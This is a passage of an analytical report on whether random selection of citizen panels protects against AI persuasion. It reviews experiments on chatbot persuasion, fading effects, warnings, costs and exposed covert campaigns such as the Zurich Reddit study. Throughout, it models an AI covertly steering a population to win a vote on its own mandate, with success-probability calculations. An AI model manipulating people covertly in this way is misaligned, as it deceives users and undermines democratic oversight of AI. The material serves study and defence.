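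Secrecy would protect members less from a chatbot's influence, because they might consult it themselves. The Irish organisers banned phones at the tables during discussions, but Laffoy thought a longer ban impractical and worried about what members would read on social media between sessions. A member today could also ask a chatbot to explain the briefing papers, and her questions alone might reveal to the company that runs it that she was on the panel.

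## Laboratory experiments on AI persuasion: how much does knowing the target add?

A chatbot that could tell a user was on the panel could tailor its arguments to her. Organisers use late random selection to prevent this, so part of the lottery's value depends on how much more persuasive an argument is when the persuader knows who will hear it. Researchers have measured this by having AI models argue with paid participants, sometimes with personal information about them and sometimes without.

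### What personal information added

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these tests, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and a politically balanced list of 707 issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a 0–100 scale, exchanged two to ten messages with a model, and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. They measured its effect as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

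They personalised the arguments in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. They also trained some models further on earlier conversations, about half of which came with nine more facts about the person, such as age, party and trust in AI. The most elaborate method used a second model to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would persuade that person most.

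Personalising added 0.43 percentage points of agreement on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, adding 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

The average conversation shifted agreement by 9.4 points, so personal information was worth about 5 percent of the total. A persuader without it could make up the loss by talking to about 5 percent more people. In the worked example's terms, if the pool is evenly divided and the panel has 101 members, an extra 0.43 points raises the AI's chance of winning from 50 to about 53 percent, and an extra 2.29 points raises it to about 68 percent. (This treats a point of average agreement as a point of support, which is only roughly right.)

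Two smaller experiments had similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader's politics and demographics were persuasive, but no more so than its best general message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports shifts of 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear gain from tailoring messages or from using a conversation instead of a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text.

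Even without personal information, the models in the 2025 experiments could respond to whatever participants told them, so the 0.43 points are the added effect of knowing something about people beforehand. An AI that people use every day keeps this advantage under late random selection. It may remember a user's job, worries and politics from earlier conversations, and it could tailor its case to everyone in the pool without knowing which of them will decide.

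### Arguments that work on nearly everyone

The other large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI's strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The AI still shifted average agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

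The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. This left the AI 4.1 points ahead. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

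So the AI's lead seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it could supply, which doesn't depend on knowing the listener. It led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by demographics, politics and psychology into 49 overlapping groups, and the lead was statistically significant in 45 of them. These results give no sign that the lead depended on a particular kind of audience, but they compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't prove that every group was equally easy to persuade.

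This suits pool-wide persuasion because a lottery fills the panel, on average, in proportion to the groups in the pool:

Average shift on the panel = Σ w(g) · e(g), summed over all groups g

Here w(g) is the group's share of the pool and e(g) is the effect of the message on that group. If a message moves one tenth of the population by 20 points and has no effect on anyone else, it moves the panel by 2 points on average. A message that moves everyone by 5 points moves the panel by 5, so it is the better choice when the persuader doesn't know who the members are. If the persuader knew, it could use the first message on the members who would respond to it and the second on the rest.

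A uniform effect is also harder to recognise in a survey. A pollster would look for a cause if support for a broad mandate jumped only among young men in two cities, but a five-point rise in every group would look like a change in the national mood.

The lottery makes influence harder mainly by increasing the number of people the AI has to persuade. Among participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. At the AI's rate, an AI that needed six converts on a known panel could expect to get them by talking to about 13 opponents. Without the names, it would have to talk to about a million opponents in the pool to gain the 495,000 converts that give it an even chance. Each argument would be nearly as persuasive in both cases. The calculation somewhat overstates the AI's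 influence, because it attributes every change of side to the AI and assumes that nobody changes back before the vote.

### Studies in which tailoring helped

Some researchers have found larger benefits from knowing the audience. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked a model to write iPhone advertisements for different personalities, such as someone "reserved and quiet". Participants tended to prefer advertisements that matched their own openness, conscientiousness or extraversion. They showed no such preference for advertisements that matched their agreeableness.

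Two studies found a similar result with political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK: *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025). In both, people rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its wording suited how open they were to new experiences. Carrella and colleagues recruited only people near the top or bottom of the openness scale, where a match probably matters most.

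Context can help too, but less reliably. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, had a model answer abusive posts on Reddit. Raters found some replies more persuasive when the model had seen the conversation and the user's earlier posts, but several other ways of adding context made the replies worse. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran two experiments on charity appeals. Personalising made the appeals more effective in one experiment. In the other, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person were less effective, so a persuader with poor data might do better with a general message.

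Most of these studies asked people how persuasive a message seemed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. Someone may like a policy advertisement written in her own style without changing her opinion of the policy. The paper still describes the evidence on tailoring as divided.

This doesn't account for all the contrary evidence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies released up to October 2025, describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and the researchers measured their opinions before and after. GPT-4 was significantly more successful when it was given basic facts about its opponent, while the same facts did not help human debaters. But the survey also describes an experiment on the Polish presidential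 election in which removing the personalisation did not make the AI less persuasive.

Noels and colleagues suspect that the negative results reflect how little anyone yet knows about personalising well. Part of their argument is that a persuader that knows its listener can always ignore that knowledge and use the general message, so the knowledge cannot lower the best result the persuader can achieve. That is a good reason to treat 0.43 points as an estimate for the methods of 2025 and not as a limit. The possibility of better methods matters less for the lottery than it seems, because an AI with a memory of its users could apply them to the whole pool as well.

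### What else a persuader can do with a name

All these experiments compare one message with another. A persuader who had the names of the panel could also offer a member a job, threaten her, or ask her brother to put in a word, and none of the experiments allowed this. In the comparison with debaters, the persuaders and participants were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Someone who wanted a particular member's vote could try to get a friend of hers to ask for it.

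Such methods are expensive or risky to use on ten million people, and they are the main thing a lottery protects against. The small gain from tailoring therefore understates how useful it is to know who has been drawn.

Repeated contact is different, because a popular chatbot already has it with much of the pool. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some versions had information about the participant from a survey or earlier conversations, and one kept no information from day to day. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. The study wasn't about politics, and people can feel close to a chatbot without adopting its opinions. But it suggests that an AI could gain some of a friend's standing without knowing who will be drawn.

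### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again a month later and found that between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. In the later study, 2,782 people rated the same issues again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

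Given these figures, the date of the decision matters a great deal. Suppose the AI has one such conversation with everyone in a pool where 45 percent support the broad mandate. If a panel of 101 is drawn the same day, support is about 58 percent and the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning the panel over. If the panel is drawn ten months later, support is about 47 percent and the chance is 27 percent, compared with 16 percent if the AI had done nothing.

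Organisers could use this by keeping the date secret as well as the names. A persuader who didn't know when the panel would meet would have to renew the effect every few weeks. That would be expensive for a campaign that pays for each conversation, but would add little cost for a chatbot that people come back to anyway. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations only maintain the effect or add to it, but adding to it would be much worse for the lottery.

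### More claims, and more false ones

The methods that made AI more persuasive in 2025 also tended to make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81 percent accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent otherwise. In the conversations the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the average shift was 15.9 points and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

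The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims didn't add to the persuasive effect once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

Participants rarely noticed false claims. In the comparison with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the participant felt that the other side had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This counts against the optimistic view of the lottery, which assumes that some of the many people the AI has to reach will notice something wrong. People who can't recognise false statements are even less likely to object to true ones selected to persuade them.

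An auditor would do better. The AI fact-checker's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), so an auditor could use it to check a large sample of conversations at little cost. Pool-wide persuasion would produce millions of conversations, while a private approach to a panel member might leave no record. But the company that runs the chatbot holds the conversations, and many contain things that users would not want an auditor to read. A persuader could also pass the check by using only accurate claims that favoured its side.

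### Warnings that can reach a whole population

A defence against persuasion aimed at the whole pool has to protect both the people who will be drawn and those who never will. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that helps.

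Each of 1,500 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. All participants were told that a campaign for the policy was behind the conversation. One group was told nothing else, a second also saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for.

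Average agreement rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one. Almost everyone had already realised that they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. Among participants who saw the instructions, agreement rose by only 6.3 points. They also found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had picked issues on which earlier participants were fairly easy to persuade, so seeing the instructions might reduce persuasion by fewer points on other issues.

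Showing people the instructions also deals with attribution, as long as the instructions are genuine. But outside a laboratory, the public would depend on what the company chose to reveal, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest company might have nothing to reveal if the AI had acquired a preference for broad mandates in training, because that preference would not appear in the instructions.

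A general warning doesn't have this problem. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a very short lesson before a political conversation. The lesson explained that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can instruct the models to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

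In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of fifteen political questions, and some also learned which way the AI would argue. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's view. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Learning the direction of the argument made no significant difference, although the second experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. Trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

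A warning lowers the AI's chance of winning more when the panel is large. If persuasion would have raised support in the pool from 45 to 50 percent and a warning halves that gain, the AI's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 31 percent with a panel of 101 and to about 6 percent with a panel of 1,001.

Warnings don't always work. Carrella and colleagues put a pop-up over some of their political advertisements saying that the style seemed tailored to appeal to the reader, and it made no meaningful difference. One likely reason is that people already know a political advertisement is trying to persuade them, while many expect a chatbot just to answer their questions. If so, warnings about chatbots could stop working once people learn to expect persuasion from them, or see the same notice so often that they stop reading it.

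The timing of the warning may also matter. People in both 2026 experiments saw it before the conversation, so the results don't show that organisers could wait until the panel's first morning and then undo a year of slanted answers. A warning would have to reach the whole pool while the persuasion was going on. The most convenient place for it would be the chatbot's own screen, but the company that controls that screen may be the one that wants the broad mandate.

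Slowing the AI down might also help, and this wouldn't require knowing what the AI was trying to achieve. In the comparison with debaters, the limit on length and speed reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, a little under a third. Users would dislike a chatbot that took a minute and a half to write fifty words, but a company could apply the limit only to questions about the mandate.

### What a paid conversation leaves untested

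Participants in these experiments agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, and most had to exchange at least two or three messages before they could continue. The experiments therefore measured effects on people who listen, and provide little evidence of how many would listen to a political chatbot by choice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their design also misses anyone who would have left after reading the disclosure, so an honest disclosure could protect people more than they measured.

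Most of the experiments also measured opinions rather than actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

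Opinions are probably the better guide for a panel that votes on the spot, since the members are already in the room. Recruitment is closer to the petition, because an AI that can get supporters to sign might also get more of them to volunteer. Giving up several weekends is a much bigger commitment than typing an email address, so the effect would presumably be smaller.

These experiments also differ from ordinary chatbot use because the researchers told their models to persuade, usually as hard as they could, on policies in which the models had no stake. Someone who asks for help with a tax form and gets a sentence in praise of AI receives a much weaker message, but may receive it hundreds of times. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Potter and colleagues on the 2024 American presidential election, which Cima and colleagues cite as showing that biased models can shift opinions even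 when nobody designed them to persuade. According to Noels and colleagues, nearly 20 percent of Trump supporters reduced their support after talking to a model. The participants still knew, though, that the conversation was about politics.

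## A field experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot, and the cost of reaching people

In the laboratory, researchers paid people to discuss a policy with an AI. To shift the views of a whole pool before a draw, an AI would probably have to slip its arguments into conversations people had started for their own reasons. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that works.

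### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects came to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

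The comparison probably favours the open conversation, because it came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. But if 40 percent of that effect lasted a month, as in the 2025 laboratory experiments, about 8 points would remain, still far more than the covert chatbot's effect.

The one-point figure is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. The unadjusted difference between two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about four points, so the true covert effect could be zero, or as large as five points. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow the range, and even five points is much less than 21.

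The average also combines how often the topic arose with how much the arguments moved people when it did, and the two matter separately for a vote on an AI mandate. If the policy came up in conversation with every user, the arguments moved people by only one point. If it came up with one user in twenty, they moved those users by about 20 points, nearly as much as an open conversation.

The covert method is weak in the first case, while in the second it is strong but has few opportunities to work, and a public vote would create more. If half the pool asked a chatbot about the mandate before the draw, a 20-point effect on those people would raise support in the whole pool by 10 points. In the worked example, that would raise the AI's chance of winning from 16 to 84 percent.

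### Why the hidden arguments were weak

Hiding the persuasion does not in itself seem to weaken an argument, and if anything it helps the persuader. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot that said it was human with one that said it was an AI, and found no significant difference in how far they moved people's views on immigration. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, found that telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. But when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, the effect halved.

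The covert chatbot probably had a weak effect because it had to wait for its topic to come up and then say little. In the comparison with elite debaters, the AI's lead came mostly from the quantity of information it could supply, and a persuader that has to stay hidden can't supply much. Someone who asks for help with a household budget might accept a sentence about the minimum wage, but would wonder why the chatbot had added eight paragraphs of statistics or returned to the subject the next day. The chatbot could have more effect by raising the policy unprompted, but that would make its purpose easier to see.

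Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is good when the policy at issue is one that people rarely ask chatbots about.

It is weaker where users raise the subject themselves, as shoppers do. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran experiments in which 2,012 people, unaware of any promotion, chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI agent. When people are already shopping for a book, a hidden promoter doesn't have to steer the conversation towards books. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report that many participants in their research on undisclosed advertising said the AI had influenced their decisions.

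Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a proposed mandate is in much the same position as the person choosing a book. She has asked for a long answer full of facts, so the chatbot can argue at length without revealing that it is trying to persuade her. The conflict between hiding persuasion and making it strong is therefore likely to be mildest just before a vote, when people are most curious and an effect has the least time to fade.

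### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, following John Zaller's work of 1992. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. In a simple form:

Average shift in the pool = share of the pool that receives the message × average shift among those who receive it

Most laboratory experiments measure only how persuasive a message is to those who receive it, because everyone in them does. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on political advertising, misinformation and AI propaganda, criticises research for focusing on how persuasive content is and neglecting how many people see it.

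Chen and colleagues tried to measure both factors. They began with two survey experiments, which had 10,417 participants in total. In the first, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, while other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The video changed opinions about as much as the chatbot did, both immediately and five weeks later. In the second, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

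They then tried to recruit people for conversations in three ways:

| Method | Cost of one conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes, as the worked example did, that each conversation has a lasting effect of five points.

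For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. They asked 12 experts how much of a laboratory effect would remain when people saw the advertisement on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduced a five-point effect to 0.05 points per viewer. At $50 per thousand views, this works out to $100 per persuaded voter.

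They made no such reduction for the chatbot, although they found that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage with it than people on Prolific. The ranking depends heavily on this choice. If the advertisement kept 14 percent of its effect, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent, it would cost roughly $340 to $530. The published figures are therefore not enough to establish that AI persuasion is the cheaper method.

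A campaign also could not buy as many conversations as it wanted at these prices. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, and 73 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

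In the worked example, the AI needed 495,000 converts for an even chance, at a cost of up to $37 million. An outsider with $37 million to spend could not win that many through the Meta advertisement, because too few people would talk to the chatbot. If all ten million people in the pool saw the advertisement, about 88,000 would hold a conversation and about 4,400 would change their minds, raising support from 45 to 45.04 percent.

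Not knowing the panel members' names therefore hurts an outside campaign more than one would guess from the price per convert. A campaign that knew the names would still have to get the members' attention, but it could spend thousands of dollars on each of 101 people, which it could not do for ten million.

The chatbots in these experiments ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their 2026 follow-up, Chen and colleagues tested later models, beginning in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and companies have since released stronger ones. A better model raises the second factor in the formula. If the lasting effect were 7 points instead of 5, the Meta advertisement would convert about 6,200 people in the pool of ten million, still little more than 1 percent of the number the AI needs.

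### Where are the effects outside the laboratory?

By the autumn of 2026, several writers were asking why such persuasive systems were having so little visible effect on politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) first considers that November's American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90 percent. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have outperformed the polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in important races.

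This is weak evidence about chatbots. An advertisement made with AI lacks the back-and-forth that made the laboratory conversations effective. Polls can also be wrong for many other reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point shift in either direction, the size of the shift in Kalla's experiment.

Campaigns that texted voters are a closer test because their chatbots did hold conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can handle thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used such a system because he wanted to hear from more voters than his staff could reach.

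According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that response rate, texting the whole pool of ten million would start about 170,000 conversations. Even if each had the 19-point effect of the most persuasive model in the 2026 follow-up, the AI would gain only about 32,000 supporters.

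Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. A canvasser first has to get people to listen. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, gives a similar account in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Simon considers it harder to get people's attention than to be persuasive, and expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

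Linch (2026) is more tentative in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch guesses that current AI systems are somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include relationship-building, deception and mass campaigns. AI does better than that in experiments, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI influence is visible in the world.

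One of those experiments involved real money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study with the elite debaters, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. Linch objects that the canvassers asked for fractions of a pound, so the result may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

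Linch also gives two reasons why experiments may understate what AI can do. Researchers publish well after companies release new models, and ethics rules stop them from letting a model lie freely, as someone with bad intentions would. Stronger or less honest arguments would not solve the attention problem that Tadepalli and Simon describe, but they would matter more to a persuader that already had people's attention.

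Most of the evidence in this debate concerns outsiders who must interrupt people to reach them. Tadepalli sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. A company whose chatbot half the pool already uses is closer to that case than to a campaign sending unwanted texts. Kalla's experiment is the best available evidence for such a company, and the effect was also small. But people chose their own topics, so having their attention did not guarantee they would receive the argument.

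### How much a small shift could matter

A one-point shift in support matters little in most elections, but a panel vote may be close. If support for the broad mandate rises from 49 to 50 percent, the AI's chance of winning rises from about 42 to 50 percent with a 101-member panel, and from 26 to 50 percent with a 1,001-member panel.

Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and the experimental effect doesn't translate directly into a one-point rise in support. An AI that wanted the broad mandate would argue only with people who didn't support it. If it converted one in a hundred of them, support would rise from 49 to about 49.5 percent, and the mandate's chance of winning would rise from 42 to 46 percent. The AI would have to convert two in a hundred to make the chance even.

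A one-point rise in a pool of ten million means 100,000 new supporters. At Chen and colleagues' prices, an outside campaign would pay $4.8 million to $7.4 million for them, if it could find enough people willing to talk. The company that runs the chatbot would pay for writing an instruction and for slightly longer answers. But the random draw makes influence harder for the company too, because on a known panel with 49 supporters it would need only two converts and could target the members most likely to change sides.

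A longer campaign might achieve more, depending on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose the AI gains g points each month and a fraction r of its earlier gains survives each month. After many months, the total approaches:

Long-run shift = g / (1 − r)

If 40 percent of the effect survives each month, a total of one point after two months implies a monthly gain of about 0.7 points, and the total never rises above 1.2. If nothing fades, the gain is half a point a month, or six points in a year. The laboratory results suggest a total between these two, because the effects faded quickly at first and then more slowly, with about 15 percent left after ten months in the study with the debaters. On that pattern, a year of covert persuasion would add up to a little over two points. Two points would raise the AI's chance from 42 to 58 percent in a pool that started at 49 percent support.

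That estimate assumes the hundredth argument works as well as the first. It might work less well, since people tire of a point they have heard before. Chen and colleagues expect the opposite, because users may come to trust a chatbot and feel attached to it.

An AI could also influence the vote through many topics at once. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for one economic policy to come up, whereas opinions about AI can form during any conversation in which the system is helpful, modest about its mistakes or dismissive of its critics. The experiment could not measure goodwill that comes just from using a chatbot, because the comparison group used one too. The objection to late random selection is therefore most plausible when the mandate concerns the chatbot itself, and the experiment is least informative about that case.

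### Finding a one-point effect

Ordinary polls would almost certainly miss a shift of this size, since a sample of 1,000 can reliably detect only shifts of about six points or more. Individual users are also unlikely to notice it, because each sees a few remarks on a subject they raised themselves. Contrary to the optimistic view of the lottery, spreading the influence across the pool made it harder to notice in this case.

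Kalla could attribute the difference between the groups to the chatbot because the experiment assigned people to the versions at random. But a small effect is still hard to measure. An experiment that didn't adjust for people's earlier opinions would need about 39,000 people in each group, as many as a pollster needs in each wave, to have a good chance of finding a one-point effect.

A company with millions of users could easily run an experiment of that size, and some of its staff already know how, because technology companies routinely compare versions of a product on random groups of users. An outside investigator would have to recruit 78,000 people and persuade half of them to use another chatbot for two months. Paying each participant just $20 would cost about $1.6 million.

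Proving that someone had tried to influence users could be much cheaper. Kalla's chatbot argued covertly because researchers had built it to, and a company that did the same would probably leave behind written instructions or training examples. An investigator with access to those records could identify who had approved them without interviewing anyone, though the records would not show whether the arguments had changed the panel's verdict.

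## Covert campaigns that came to light: the Reddit experiment and OpenAI's account bans

Unlike Kalla, someone investigating a real covert campaign has no comparison group, and may have only a few odd messages to start from. Two disclosures, one in 2025 and one in 2026, give some idea of how investigators use such clues to find who is responsible. University researchers admitted that they had posted AI-written arguments on Reddit, a discussion site, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that it linked to Russian and Iranian propaganda. Neither case involved a lottery, so they can't show whether blocking targeted influence pushes it towards the public. But they are good evidence on how to detect influence that is spread over many people and attribute it to a source.

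### Four months on a debating forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich answered these posts with AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary people. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in the archive that the forum's moderators later released. PC Gamer reports more than 1,700, so the archive may be incomplete.

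For some comments, the researchers first had an AI model guess the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts. They also gave some accounts an invented life story that lent weight to the argument. The invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

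The moderators did not know about the experiment until the researchers told them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. Its ethics approval included a disclosure step. The moderators told users on 26 April, in an announcement that the AI Incident Database reprinted as *META* (2025).

Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service before the researchers came forward, and only 13 were still active when the moderators made their announcement. It is unclear which rules the removed accounts had broken or whether users had complained. There is no sign that anyone at Reddit had linked the accounts to one another. According to 404 Media, Reddit's chief legal officer told users that neither the moderators nor the company had known about the work ahead of time.

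Users could easily have missed the campaign. Its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so someone who posted an opinion would rarely get more than one of them in reply. The average account wrote about 46 comments in four months, or one every two or three days, which is not many for someone who debates often.

However, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence about what would happen in a larger campaign. Even if none of the people who started those 1,515 threads reported anything, the true reporting rate could still be as high as one in 500 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In the worked example, a rate of one in a million made a report almost certain, because the AI had to reach five million people.

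A 404 Media article reposted on the forum Administrata quotes the researchers as saying that their comments earned 137 deltas, about one for every 11 comments in the archive. At that rate, an AI that needed 495,000 converts would have to post about 5.5 million comments, some 3,600 times as many as the archive holds. It would probably need even more, because people on the Reddit forum have asked for counterarguments and may award a delta for a good point without changing how they would vote.

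The moderators complained to the university, objecting among other things that the researchers had switched from the arguments the ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without asking it again. According to Swissinfo, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible. After the complaint, it gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but judged the risks minimal and did not oppose publication.

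Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that Reddit later improved its automated detection. It also reports that the university would not name the researchers, so the public learned only which institution they belonged to, even though they had confessed.

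### A pattern visible only in bulk

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived comments and checked samples by hand. They found that 67 percent of the comments referred to the identity of the other person or a group, or claimed one for the account. About 75 percent appealed to outside sources such as laws and research, and 65 percent claimed personal experience, which the models could not have had. Nearly all the comments (93 percent) disagreed with or corrected the other person, though 73 percent also conceded something.

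Human comments on the forum rely much less on authority and disagreement than the AI-generated ones, according to Jaidka and Ahmed. Their figures for humans come from earlier studies of the forum, not replies in the same threads, so different topics may explain some of the gap. They also did not test which of these habits changed anyone's mind. The archive doesn't record which model or method produced each comment, so only the researchers who ran the experiment could work that out.

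A single comment that cites a law and mentions a personal experience looks normal, but hundreds of them, half between 200 and 256 words long, look much more like the work of one source. An investigator can see this pattern only by knowing which accounts to group, and in this case the researchers supplied the list.

### What the ChatGPT accounts gave away

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign targeted Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators circulated forged documents and recordings and ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center, fronted by an invented director. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI believes the centre's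 local staff worked in good faith, without knowing who employed them.

The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets over 15 months.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to produce propaganda. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that they wanted to do less work, but that this "helped get them caught".

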